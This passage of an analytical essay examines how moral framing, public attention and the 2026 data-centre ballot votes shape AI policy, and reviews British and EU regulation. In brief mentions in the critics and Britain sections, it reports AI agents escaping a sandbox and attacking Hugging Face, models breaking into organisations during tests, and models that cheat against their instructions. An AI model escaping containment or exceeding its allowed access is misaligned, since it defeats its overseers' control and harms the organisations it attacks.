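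Moral conviction might also make a coalition more active. Skitka and colleagues describe a combined analysis of more than 39,000 responses on 40 issues, in which people with stronger moral convictions were more likely to vote and campaign. The link was equally strong on the left and the right. This could matter a lot for AI, because most people who think extinction is likely do not make it a priority. But the analysis doesn't prove that conviction makes people act. Some may start campaigning because a friend asks them to, and only later see the cause as moral.

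The closest real-world example is the Statement on Superintelligence, which both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice signed, but they may have done so more because its wording was vague than because of any moral appeal.

### Less room for compromise

There is stronger evidence that moral conviction makes people less willing to compromise. *No Compromise* (Ryan, 2017) reports three studies in which people who saw issues in moral terms opposed compromises, punished politicians who made them and gave up material gains. Pacific Standard's *Why Political Compromise Is So Hard* describes two of the studies. In one, Ryan asked 1,610 people about five political issues. In the other, 1,345 people chose between two candidates who shared their view on Social Security (the American state pension), only one of whom was willing to negotiate. People were less likely to support that candidate if they held an extreme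 position or saw the issue in moral terms.

Neither how important people considered an issue nor how much it affected them personally predicted their resistance to compromise. So someone could rank AI near the bottom of her priorities and still be angry with a senator who traded away half of a testing bill. Ryan chose Social Security because people don't usually think of it as a moral issue, so a dry subject like AI testing could provoke the same reaction.

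Ryan measured convictions that people already had. *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes* (Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues, 2022) tested whether moral language creates such convictions, in three experiments with about 4,750 American adults. The first was about crime surveillance technology and the other two were about hiring algorithms. Some participants read a moral argument against the technology, which used words like "harm" and "immoral" or, in one version of the surveillance message, "liberty". Others read that the technology was expensive and inefficient, and a control group read only a neutral description.

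The moral and practical arguments both turned people against the technology. But the moral arguments made readers see their position as more of a moral matter, and the practical ones less of one. In the third experiment, the moral argument also made people less willing to compromise. Kodapanakkal and colleagues measured this with questions about a political candidate and a manager, and with a bargaining game that offered a financial incentive. Their exploratory analysis suggests that anger and disgust turned the issue into a moral one, and that thinking about the expense made it less of one.

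This experiment is the most relevant to AI policy, because hiring algorithms are often AI systems and few people had firm opinions about them, but the effects were small. Kodapanakkal and colleagues planned the third experiment to detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, based on what they had found in the second. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen reader of one message would score higher than a randomly chosen reader of the other about 56 times in 100. They questioned people immediately after a single message. A year of speeches and advertisements might have a larger effect, or people might stop listening.

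Moral conviction could cause particular trouble for a testing law, which only settles disputes if people accept the testers' verdict. Skitka and colleagues describe research on a Supreme Court decision that let states allow doctors to help terminally ill patients die. Opponents with strong moral convictions considered the decision unfair and not binding, regardless of how legitimate they had thought the Court was beforehand. In another study, people who read about a legal decision that violated their moral convictions were more likely to steal a pen the researchers had lent them. If a government agency passed a powerful new model, people who think nobody should build such models would probably conclude that the agency was corrupt or useless.

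Refusing to compromise can be the right choice. If a compromise lets companies mark their own tests, for example, a campaigner may be right to reject it and wait for a better bill, although she may end up with no bill at all. Kodapanakkal and colleagues accept that entrenching people's views can be a reasonable aim for someone who is sure those views are right. Kovacheff, Schwartz and colleagues are more worried, arguing in *The Problem with Morality* that moral convictions lead people to reject scientific facts and to oppose technologies that could improve health.

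These studies are about ordinary citizens, and legislators may behave differently. Hawley, who promises to protect Americans from AI companies, still wrote a testing bill with a Democrat. A politician can use moral language in public and negotiate the details of a bill in private, as long as the voters he has stirred up don't punish him for compromising.

### Has AI become a party issue?

An issue sorts by party when people's views on it come to match their party's. Moral language could speed this up. If Democrats mostly talk about fairness to workers, for example, Republicans may see the whole subject as Democratic. Skitka and colleagues also report that people keep a greater distance from those who disagree with them on an issue they moralise, and even sit further away from them. People who mix mainly with their own side would then hear fewer arguments from the other side.

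By November 2026 some politicians had begun to split over AI along party lines. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that Trump said places that reject data centres would become "backwards and poor". In Ohio, Sherrod Brown's advertisements called his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". In Texas the Democrat Gina Hinojosa, who wanted an immediate moratorium on data centres, unseated Governor Greg Abbott.

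There were plenty of exceptions to the party divide. According to Andrew Mamo, whom Mills quotes, both Abbott and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, had become more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. The divide was not very deep, since politicians on both sides were moving in the same direction.

Voters had divided even less. In exit polls reported by the Cato Institute (2026), AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor for 55 per cent of voters in Ohio, 57 per cent in Texas and 53 per cent in Mississippi. The shares who expected AI to harm society were 58, 56 and 55 per cent respectively. Mississippi is one of the most reliably Republican states, so its results should have differed more if AI were already a party issue.

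Local votes on data centres suggest the same thing. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told *Newsweek*'s panel that there was little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the areas that passed restrictions. Town-wide results don't show how individuals voted, but a very large majority limits how much the parties can have differed. If 60 per cent of a town's voters are Republicans and 80 per cent of its voters support a ban, at least two-thirds of the Republicans must have supported it.

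The parties' voters differ more in how important they consider the subject. UA.News' *US voters backed restrictions on data centers in 40 votes*, citing CNBC, reports that Democrats rated data centres as more important than Republicans did. The Cato Institute notes that voters who gave AI and data centres a lot of weight were more likely to prefer the Democratic candidate. Democrats may have won these voters over by campaigning on data centres, or people who were already voting Democrat may have picked up their candidate's complaints. In October polls, Democrats were also more likely than Republicans to call AI bad for society.

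Party sorting seems to have begun among politicians and, to a lesser extent, among voters, but whether moral language caused it is unclear. Trump's remark was about prosperity, and a president who takes one side of an issue can divide voters without any talk of right and wrong. To test the effect of moral language fairly, researchers could show Republicans and Democrats the same moral argument about AI, with and without a party label, and check whether their opinions moved apart.

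### What voters against data centres wanted

People who agree that AI is wrong may want different laws, even if their coalition holds together. A parent may want age limits on chatbots, an illustrator may want payment for her work, and a safety researcher may want to halt the training of more powerful models. All three could applaud the same speech about human dignity, as readers of Pope Leo's encyclical did, but a lawmaker could not tell from their applause which bill to write.

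The local votes of 3 November 2026 show that it can be hard to tell what a large majority wants, even after a vote on a specific text. The side opposing data centre development won 40 of 41 contests across ten states. According to Mills, voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped developers. The exception was Harwood, a North Dakota town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected an extra review for large industrial projects. Other trackers counted up to 47 measures and got much the same result.

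Ohio held 21 of the 41 contests and passed 17 restrictions on data centres, well over half of the 27 that passed nationwide. The Cato Institute describes all 21 as restrictions that passed, but WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026) reports that four of the votes were in the city of Wilmington, where about 80 per cent rejected zoning changes that would have allowed data centres on particular plots.

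The measures differed a good deal:

- Eleven of Ohio's 21 were bans, which passed with an average of about 73 per cent, according to WOWO's *Data Center Industry Reassesses Ohio After Voters Reject 21 Local Ballot Measures*.
- Many measures, particularly in the Midwest, applied only to sites above a certain electrical demand, typically 25 megawatts, and some lasted for a limited period such as 180 days, as National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) explains.
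- One in Kansas banned data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day for ten years, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

In Piqua, Ohio, voters also removed three city commissioners, including the mayor, who had approved a data centre for Meta.

Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 contests, which makes opposition look more uniform than it is, because most votes took place where opponents had already organised. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that a statewide group, Conserve Ohio, worked with more than a dozen communities on the wording. In an October poll by Ohio Northern University, 55 per cent of Ohio adults opposed data centres in their communities, while 73 per cent of voters backed the bans. Undecided respondents probably account for some of that gap. Still, a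 national survey that The New Republic cites found 75 per cent opposed to local data centres, so opposition is not confined to a few towns.

Nobody seems to have surveyed voters in these towns about their reasons, so the evidence comes from reporters, organisers and focus groups. WVXU's reporter heard most about electricity bills, from people already making difficult choices about money. Others mentioned noise, pollution, water and officials who kept projects secret. In Upper Sandusky, where nearly 77 per cent voted for a ban, organisers worried about farmland. One of them, Angela Huffman, objected to tax breaks for developers and to the public's lack of influence, but said she was not against AI or development in general.

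Other opponents had broader complaints. Barry Blankenship, who led the campaign in Trenton, Ohio, said the result showed that people could "beat big tech". Persily thought that distrust of technology companies, and the AI executives' own warnings about job losses, had affected how people saw the buildings. Mamo said the voters he met were angry because the world seemed to be "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control. Persily and Mamo were interpreting what they had heard, and neither had measured how many votes these feelings explained.

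Which motive was most common matters because a company can deal with some of these complaints but not others. It can pay for its own power lines, and a state can end a tax break. Amy Acton, the Democrat elected governor of Ohio, supports what she calls a conditional moratorium, under which companies could build if they covered all the utility costs and employed only union labour. That might satisfy a family worried about its electricity bill, but it would not address the objection of somebody who thinks AI degrades human beings.

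The most successful campaign against the AI industry so far therefore seems to have relied heavily on practical arguments. If Kodapanakkal and colleagues' results apply here, people who joined because of their electricity bills should be fairly open to compromise. The bans suggest otherwise, since they leave little room for compromise, but a town can vote for a ban because it is the only choice on the ballot. Voters might have accepted a data centre that lowered their bills if someone had offered one.

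### What the votes do about the gravest risks

A limit on data centres in one town does little about the dangers safety researchers fear most. It does not affect how a company trains its models, tests them or responds when one misbehaves, and a model trained just outside the town is as dangerous to residents as one trained inside it.

Restrictions could still help if they slowed the whole industry, because researchers would have more time to make AI safe, but so far they are unlikely to do so. WVXU reports that data centres which already have permits or are under construction will largely go ahead, and National Law Review expects demand to stay strong. OpenAI has secured 8 gigawatts of computing capacity at a planned campus in Ohio, according to UA.News. That equals the power use of 320 data centres at the common 25-megawatt limit. Companies can also build elsewhere. The Cato Institute, which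 opposes national bans but accepts local ones, points to Google's $15 billion expansion in Malaysia.

The votes may even strengthen the companies that voters dislike by protecting them from smaller rivals. National Law Review notes that existing data centres will face less competition and may be able to charge higher rents. The largest AI companies already have sites or can pay those rents, but a start-up or a university may not be able to afford them.

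A statewide ban would have more effect. Conserve Ohio is collecting signatures for a constitutional amendment that would prohibit data centres above 25 megawatts, and it hopes to put the amendment to voters in 2027. More than 200 data centres are planned or under construction in Ohio. But even if the amendment stopped half of them, developers could look for sites in the other 49 states.

Persily told the panel that existing liability law could handle some specific harms but not existential risk. He suggested testing before release and incident reporting, which address loss of control more directly, but none of the 41 contests concerned either. A politician who promised both a data centre ban and mandatory testing might win the votes of people who wanted only the ban, and could then drop the testing without upsetting many of them.

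### Critics of extinction talk

Some critics think that talk of extinction is a kind of moral or religious campaign presented as science. *Building God, Fearing Doom* (Woodward, 2026) introduces a Religion News Service podcast about "a theology of sorts" in Silicon Valley. Some people there hope AI will cure disease and even overcome death, while others expect it to end civilisation, which understandably reminds people of heaven and the apocalypse.

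Comparing fear of AI extinction to religion fairly describes how some people talk, but it is a poor argument against what they say. The comparison applies equally to those who want to build AI as fast as possible, so it gives no reason to side with them over the pessimists. Descriptions of nuclear war also resemble the Book of Revelation, yet nuclear weapons are real. Pope Leo left extinction out of his encyclical, though one might expect churches to be the keenest supporters of this fear if it were mainly a religious impulse.

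Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. One claim, for example, was that AI would develop motives as it became aware of its own mortality. Few of the papers discussed who owns AI, what infrastructure it needs or how governments might respond. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil argue that influential people in Silicon Valley use alarming predictions to gain attention, power and investment, and that this makes it harder to regulate the harms AI already causes. They want regulators to focus less on the worst imaginable outcome and more on how companies build and use AI today.

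Bareis and colleagues' criticism of the weaker papers is convincing. The extinction argument set out at the start does not depend on machines having feelings, though a machine that feared death would be alarming. Bareis and colleagues limited their review to journals in two academic databases because they expected these to have the most rigorous arguments. Yet they note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate, so their sample leaves out much of what Yudkowsky, Soares and their critics have written, both good and bad.

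Bareis and colleagues also hold that one can judge how plausible predictions of AI escaping human control are, but not prove or disprove them. That is true of extinction as a whole, but researchers can test parts of the argument, such as whether AI agents ever break out of an environment that their developers believed was sealed. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents did so and attacked Hugging Face. Bareis and colleagues searched for papers in September 2024, so they could not have considered the attack. It makes one step of the argument harder to call pure speculation, though it doesn't show that AI will kill everyone.

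The claim that extinction talk serves the powerful is partly right. A company that calls its product dangerous also implies that the product is powerful, which may attract investors. But the industry is divided. Bareis and colleagues name Marc Andreessen among the people whose ties to Vice President JD Vance helped to move existential risk to the centre of American policymaking. Yet Andreessen is one of the largest donors to Leading the Future, the super PAC that campaigned against Bores. They also cite Trump's alliance with Elon Musk, but Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax. If extinction talk reliably served the technology industry's interests, its richest investors would probably not spend so much to defeat politicians who act on it.

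Bareis and colleagues have a stronger case when they worry about what regulators spend their time on, which Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on distraction did not examine. Bareis and colleagues cite SB 1047, the vetoed Californian safety bill, as one example. They call its language alarmist and quote its reference to models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". However, some remedies would help with both present and future harms. An agency that tests models before release could check for discrimination as well as dangerous capabilities, and companies could report both kinds of failure to the same office.

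Research on moral conviction suggests a better version of the complaint that extinction talk resembles religion, which is that moralising a position may make people too sure of it. Skitka and colleagues report that the more strongly people moralise a position, the more they regard it as objectively true, with a correlation of 0.50 across 21 issues. A campaigner who thinks it is wicked to build superintelligence may therefore become too sure that it will kill everyone, and a critic who thinks extinction talk betrays the victims of present harms may become too sure that it won't. One way to check is to ask both what evidence would change their estimates, and by how much.

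## Whether lawmakers follow public attention

Voters, journalists and politicians all talk about AI more than they did in 2022. Campaigners have good reason to spend money on winning public attention if politicians are following voters, but the money may achieve little if all three groups are reacting to the technology. Political scientists have tried to find out which is happening by checking which group starts talking about AI first. They have measured attention to AI as a whole, so their results can't show whether lawmakers respond to fears of extinction in particular.

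### Using timing

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. If the public, newspapers and members of Congress all wrote more than usual about AI that week, they may have been reacting to the crash rather than to one another. A few dozen such events over several years would produce a strong correlation between these groups even if none influenced the others.

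A vector autoregression is a statistical model that uses timing to examine which group moves first. It has one equation for each group. The equation for Congress predicts how much its members will say about AI this week from how much they, the public and the press said in earlier weeks. The equations for the public and the press work the same way. For example, Congress's own record might predict that members will send six tweets about AI this week. If they tend to send eight whenever the public tweeted unusually often about AI the week before, then the public's tweets help to predict Congress's. If Congress's tweets don't also help to predict the public's, the public is moving first.

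But the public can move first without causing Congress to follow. Anyone with a phone can post about a crash within minutes, while a congressional office may wait for a press officer's approval. The public would then move first after every crash, even if Congress ignored the public's posts. Expected events can have a similar effect. If a committee announces a hearing for the following week, enthusiasts may start posting at once, while members may wait until the hearing. The public would seem to lead Congress, although the committee had prompted both. Adding press coverage to the model accounts for one possible common cause, but researchers can't add causes that nobody has measured.

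### Congress and Twitter, 2017 to 2019

*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) is the most detailed study of this kind on AI. It uses 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles that mentioned artificial intelligence, all from 2017 to 2019. AI was a minor subject in Congress at the time. Only about one in 750 of the roughly 1.1 million tweets members sent in those years was about AI, and more than half of the members who tweeted never mentioned it.

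Schiff sorted the messages into three frames by searching for keywords. Words like "bias", "privacy" and "harm" put a message in the ethics frame, "invest" and "growth" in the innovation frame, and "China" and "arms race" in the competition frame. A message could belong to more than one frame.

He then asked how many more tweets Congress sent in weeks when the public tweeted more. The table shows the result for an increase of one standard deviation in public tweeting, roughly a typical swing from the average. The p-value is the probability of finding a link at least that strong by chance if no real link existed. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

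| Frame | Congress's usual tweets per week | Extra tweets | Increase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI tweets | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

The percentages may be a little high. Three years contain about 156 weeks, so 1,477 tweets would average about 9.5 a week rather than 6.66, and 1.49 extra tweets would be an increase of about 16 per cent. The weekly counts may leave out some tweets.

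Schiff concludes that the public leads Congress on AI. The 22.4 per cent increase in Congress's tweets is weak evidence for this, because it compares public and congressional tweets from the same week and so can't show whose increased first. He points out that the link looks much weaker in the other direction, since a typical increase in Congress's tweets went with only 2.4 per cent more public ones. But Congress sent only about seven tweets a week, compared with the public's 31,000, and small totals usually vary more in percentage terms. The same link will therefore look larger as a percentage of Congress's tweets than as a percentage of the public's. The p-values are also almost identical in the two directions, at 0.003 and 0.002, as one would expect if both groups tweeted more in the same weeks.

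When Schiff tried to predict Congress's tweets from only the previous one, two or three weeks of public tweets, the effects were "decreasing and insignificant". He argues that people on Twitter respond within days, so weekly counts hide the order of events. That is reasonable, and he could hardly have used daily counts when Congress averaged little more than one AI tweet a day, but the order of events remains unknown.

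Schiff's vector autoregression suggests a larger role for the public. It attributes 9 to 10 per cent of the variation in Congress's AI tweets to the public and 4 to 5 per cent to *The New York Times*, while the other groups explain only 1 or 2 per cent of the variation in the public's tweets. But when two groups move together in the same week, this method assigns the shared movement to whichever comes first in an order the researcher chooses. If Schiff put the public first, some of its 9 to 10 per cent may be shared reaction to the news. Even at face value, the estimates leave about 85 per cent of the variation in Congress's tweets unexplained by either the public or the newspaper.

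Schiff also reports that the members who used Twitter most responded more strongly, which would support his view, but his figures are inconsistent. He estimates that extra public attention was associated with 6.23 more AI tweets a week from the 306 most active members, but only 1.10 more from all of Congress. Both could be true only if the less active members cut their AI tweets by about five a week, and they are very unlikely to have been sending that many.

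### Did Congress ignore the public's ethical concerns?

Schiff expected that the public might especially influence Congress on the ethics of AI, since ordinary people suffer when an algorithm treats them unfairly. He found no significant link on ethics, and concluded that the public influences Congress only on AI in general or its economic effects.

A non-significant result doesn't rule out an effect. For ethics, the true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 5 per cent to a rise of about 31 per cent, compared with a rise of 4 to 36 per cent for innovation. These ranges overlap so much that the data can't show whether Congress responded to the public more on innovation than on ethics. The competition estimate is close to zero, but it is also compatible with a rise of 20 per cent, because Congress sent fewer than one tweet about competition a week.

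The choice of keywords may also have hidden a link. When Schiff checked 1,000 public tweets by hand, his keywords had found only 70 per cent of those about ethics, and 95 per cent of those about innovation. Missing tweets make a count less accurate, which usually makes a real link look weaker. The innovation list was also very broad. It included "disrupt" and words beginning with "chang", so a tweet warning that AI would change everything for the worse would have been counted as being about innovation.

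The trends are better evidence for Schiff's view. The share of Congress's AI tweets that discussed ethics rose from almost none to about half in three years, while the public's share rose only from 5 or 6 per cent to 8. Members of Congress can't have got most of their interest in ethics from people who were barely discussing it. They may have got it from experts, campaigners, newspapers, or constituents who never used the hashtag.

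### The public, or the party's supporters?

Barberá, Casas and colleagues (2019) had far more data in *Who Leads?*, though none of it was about AI. They analysed about 650,000 tweets that members of Congress sent in 2013 and 2014, and tracked 46 political issues day by day, including gun violence, the minimum wage and Ebola. Unlike Schiff, they divided the public into groups. The general public was a random sample of American Twitter users. The attentive public were users who followed at least one of five large news outlets. A party's supporters were users who followed at least three of its members of Congress and none from the other party.

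Their vector autoregression predicted each group's attention from the previous seven days. The table shows the predicted change in Congress's attention if a group that had ignored an issue devotes 10 per cent of its tweets to it for one day. The figures are percentage points added up over the next 15 days, so 3 points could mean an extra 0.2 points every day.

| Group whose attention rises | Response of Democrats in Congress | Response of Republicans in Congress |
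|---|---|---|
| Their own party's supporters | about 3 | about 3 |
| The other party's supporters | 2.5 | 2 |
| Attentive public | 2.25 | about 1.75 |
| General public | 2 | 1.5 |

The table shows that members of Congress respond most to their own supporters, but they respond at least half as strongly to the general public. The general public matters less in practice mainly because it tweets so little about politics that it almost never makes a ten-point jump. The study is easy to summarise in two opposite ways. Barberá and colleagues write that legislators are more likely to follow than to lead discussion of public issues, which sounds as though Congress follows the public as a whole. They also write that they found very little support for the idea that politicians respond to the general public, and Schiff cites them for that.

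Politicians also lead public attention to some extent. When Republicans in Congress raised their attention to an issue by ten points, their supporters' attention later rose by 1.25 points, less than half as much as the lawmakers' attention rose in response to an equal increase among supporters. However, politicians talk about politics much more than their supporters do, so large jumps in attention are more likely to start with politicians.

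The wish to please their own voters does not fully explain whom members of Congress followed, because Democrats responded more to Republican supporters, whom they had little reason to please, than to the general public. Another possible explanation is that people who follow several politicians hear political news early, so members of Congress would seem to follow them without paying them any attention. Barberá and colleagues included 36 news outlets in the model to reduce this problem, but they acknowledge that they could not rule out other common causes. They also found that changes in news coverage predicted what Congress discussed next better than the reverse. Some of the public's influence may therefore pass through the news media, which were most likely to follow the interests of party supporters.

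If Congress treats AI like these other issues, a national poll may be a poor guide to what members will do. A Democratic congresswoman might respond to Democrats who want limits on data centres long before a majority of the country puts AI among its priorities. As AI becomes more partisan, members of the two parties might also start responding to different complaints about it. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) begins to examine how that happens, using a survey of 129 state legislators and case studies of laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois.

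### Tweets are not votes

People who tweet about politics are younger, better educated, more urban and more often male than Americans in general. People who use #AI in their tweets are even less representative, and probably include many who sell AI products or work on them. That would explain why they wrote about innovation nearly four times as often as about ethics. Schiff defends using Twitter data by saying that Twitter users resemble the people who vote, attend hearings and write to their representatives. They might therefore be the people politicians listen to, but the data omit anyone who worries about AI and doesn't use Twitter.

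A politician's tweet is also a poor substitute for a vote or a bill, because it takes little effort and commits nobody to anything. In Schiff's earlier study of federal strategy documents, officials called for public participation almost everywhere, yet most of their concrete recommendations relied on experts from industry or government. Counting only the calls for participation would have overstated the public's role.

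Politicians can also influence public opinion, particularly on technical subjects. Bruinsma and colleagues describe Sören Holmberg's research on opinions about computers and robots in Sweden in the 1980s and 1990s, in which voters adopted the views of their parties' representatives rather than the reverse. Sweden has disciplined parties that tell their supporters where they stand, so an American result about whether politicians or the public lead may not hold there.

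### Emails to 7,300 offices

Experiments can establish causation, which timing alone can't. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. They chose at random whether each office received a story about AI, expert information, or only a description of the think tank, and whether the email stressed ethics or economic competition. They then recorded who clicked on links, signed up for a webinar, or attended it.

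Emails with expert information increased engagement by 28 per cent, and emails with stories increased it by 34 per cent, compared with the plain description. These are relative increases, so they may represent few additional offices. If 5 in 100 offices responded to the plain email, a 34 per cent increase would add fewer than two. Legislative offices engaged with emails about ethical issues as much as with emails about economic ones. LSE's *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), an article about the experiment, reports that this was true regardless of party.

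Schiff and Schiff's result makes it less likely that lawmakers are indifferent to the ethics of AI. Members of Congress may have seemed unresponsive to ethical tweets because so few people sent any, or because a tweet is easier to ignore than an email from a think tank. But the study tested an organisation's direct approach to legislators, which doesn't require any public attention. A click on a link also doesn't show that anyone in the office changed their mind about a law.

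### After ChatGPT

Schiff's data end almost three years before the release of ChatGPT. Ryazanov and colleagues note that public interest, judged by Google searches, then rose several orders of magnitude above the previous year's level. Findings based on a hashtag popular with enthusiasts in 2018 may not apply now that AI comes up in sermons and at school meetings. Lawmakers might respond more to a public that knows and cares more about AI, or they might already hear so much about it from companies, officials and their own staff that public attention adds little.

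One former congressional staffer thinks the press made a difference early on. In an account published by IDDP, a research institute at George Washington University, the staffer recalls the front-page *New York Times* story of February 2023 about Kevin Roose's conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had declared its love for him. Journalism about technology had caught lawmakers' attention before, the staffer writes, "but this was different". Few people would have known about the conversation if Roose had not published it, so the story is a better example of the press influencing Congress than coverage of a car crash would be. However, the account is one person's memory, and it describes lawmakers' interest but not what they did about it.

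The broadest recent figures come from *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of speeches in 33 parliaments. AI's share of substantive speech rose from 1.06 per cent in 2023 to 1.70 per cent in 2026. The share of AI speech connected to work rose from 18 to 33.8 per cent. These figures imply that speech about AI and work roughly tripled, from about 0.2 to 0.6 per cent of substantive speech. Taiwan and Singapore gave it the most attention, and the differences between countries were much larger than those between types of party.

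In Pew's American polls, concern about AI stayed level from 2023 to 2025. If concern was similarly steady in countries whose parliaments discussed AI more, growing worry can't explain the increase. But AI may have risen on voters' lists of priorities, as it did in Blue Rose's ranking, without more of them becoming worried. Members could also have been reacting to new products, job losses or one another. The yearly totals don't show whether public attention or parliamentary discussion rose first.

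Nobody seems to have published a study that uses data from after 2022 to test whether lawmakers' attention to AI follows that of the public or the press. One obstacle is that Twitter, now X, began charging researchers high prices for its data in 2023. Daily data on parliamentary speeches, news articles and searches are still available, and would be better evidence than #AI tweets.

The publication of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025 is worth studying because publishers choose release dates months ahead. If lawmakers talked more about extinction in the following weeks, a sudden accident or new product would be a less likely explanation than it was for the tweets of 2018. Researchers would still have to find out whether those lawmakers had noticed the public's interest or had just read the book.

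## What public attention changed in law and policy

Finding out whether attention changed what governments did requires looking at particular decisions. For each one, it helps to know what officials had planned beforehand, what they did after attention rose, who credits the attention and what else could explain the change. These case histories can't prove that attention caused a law, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the warnings of 2023. They can still rule out some explanations. For example, alarm in 2023 can't have caused a plan published in 2021.

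### Britain in 2023

The UK government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, presented on 29 March 2023, proposed no new legislation at first and no new regulator. Existing regulators would apply five principles, such as safety and fairness, without any legal duty to do so. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, wrote in the foreword that legislating too early could place undue burdens on businesses. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) note in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy, that the white paper called it "premature" to take specific action on the large models behind chatbots. The government also promised £100 million for a taskforce, mainly to give Britain its own capabilities in such models and encourage people to adopt them.

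In November the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. China, the United States and the EU were among the 29 signatories of its declaration, which singled out the risks of frontier AI. Sunak also turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, the first government body in the world set up to test advanced models for danger.

Cheung (2025) concludes in *Generative AI, generating crisis* that Britain changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis and to talk of a threat to humanity. The dates support this. When ministers published the white paper, ChatGPT had been available for four months and GPT-4 for two weeks. No comparable advance in the technology came between then and June, when Sunak announced the summit, but in those months Hinton left Google and the heads of the leading AI companies signed the extinction statement.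 The warnings therefore explain the change better than the technology does. In Parliament, the Conservative MP Damian Collins also cited the pause letter in a debate and argued that companies should have to demonstrate that their systems are safe.

But a prime minister can also hear warnings privately. In May 2023 Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to Ritchie and colleagues, they discussed how severe the existential risk was and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. If that conversation persuaded him, he might have done the same even if every newspaper had ignored Hinton. On the other hand, the company heads may have found it easier to raise extinction with him because he had been reading about it for weeks.

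Sunak had other reasons to want a summit. Britain was looking for a role outside the EU, he had good connections in Silicon Valley, and a House of Lords committee had proposed a global summit on AI ethics in 2018. This combination of an old proposal, a newly alarming problem and a politician who could use both fits Kingdon's theory. The taskforce's £100 million also predated the extinction statement, so the warnings probably affected how the money was spent more than whether the taskforce received it. Sunak's choice to run the taskforce was Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur who had written about slowing the race to build general AI.

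The warnings did not change the law. Shortly before the summit, Sunak said that companies should not be left to judge the safety of their own AI, but also that "the UK's answer is not to rush to regulate". In February 2024 his government accepted that every country would eventually want binding rules for the most capable models, but it did not propose any. Labour won the July election with a manifesto that promised binding regulation of the few companies that build these models. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers held back partly because they feared losing American investment. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that no bill to introduce the promised regulation appeared under Keir Starmer, and that none has yet appeared under his successor, Andy Burnham.

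The institute has outlasted the alarm of 2023, as Downs would have predicted. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, puts its annual budget at about £66 million, compared with $10 million for its American counterpart. But politicians can redirect an institution without closing it. Rachovitsa's *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes how the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025 and removed references to unequal outcomes and societal impacts from its public material. Britain also joined the United States in refusing to sign the statement from that year's Paris AI summit. Rachovitsa's view that the institute now deals only with security risks seems too strong, because Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes the institute's research into models that "cheat" by doing things their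 instructions forbid, which is close to what safety researchers mean by loss of control.

British attention rose again in the autumn of 2026, after the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's admission that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI to ban superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage national security by bypassing or disabling the human authorities. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without the government's support, and Mondaq considered this one unlikely to pass. The government rejected the idea of an emergency "kill switch".

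The government offered security measures instead. The AI minister set them out in a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) says they include changes to legislation and a new system for responding to incidents. In *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats*, Woollacott (2026) questioned whether the pledges went far enough. Britain has now had two surges of attention in three years and still has no binding rule on the development of frontier AI.

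### The European law that was already under way

The EU's AI Act is the biggest AI law passed since 2022, but it can't be credited to public alarm because work on it began much earlier. The European Commission published a strategy in 2018 and a white paper in 2020, then proposed the Act in April 2021, 19 months before the release of ChatGPT. The proposal banned a few uses of AI, such as social scoring by governments, and set requirements for risky ones, such as software that sorts job applicants.

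Attention may still have changed part of the text. The 2021 proposal regulated uses of AI and contained little about general models, which can be put to almost any use. Ritchie and colleagues report that the European Parliament added provisions on general-purpose systems in June 2023. Negotiators later created a category for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It initially covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and only a handful met that threshold.

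The warnings came early enough to have influenced these additions, but at most they helped one side in an argument that had already begun. The member states' governments had been discussing general-purpose AI since 2021 and had put it into their own version of the text by December 2022. In November 2023, while the risk of extinction was still in the news, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for these models with codes of conduct.

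Britain and the EU faced the same technology and heard the same warnings in 2023, but only the EU went on to pass a binding law, the AI Act, in March 2024. The most likely reason is that EU officials already had a bill to amend, while British officials had just published a decision not to write one.

### California's veto and second attempt

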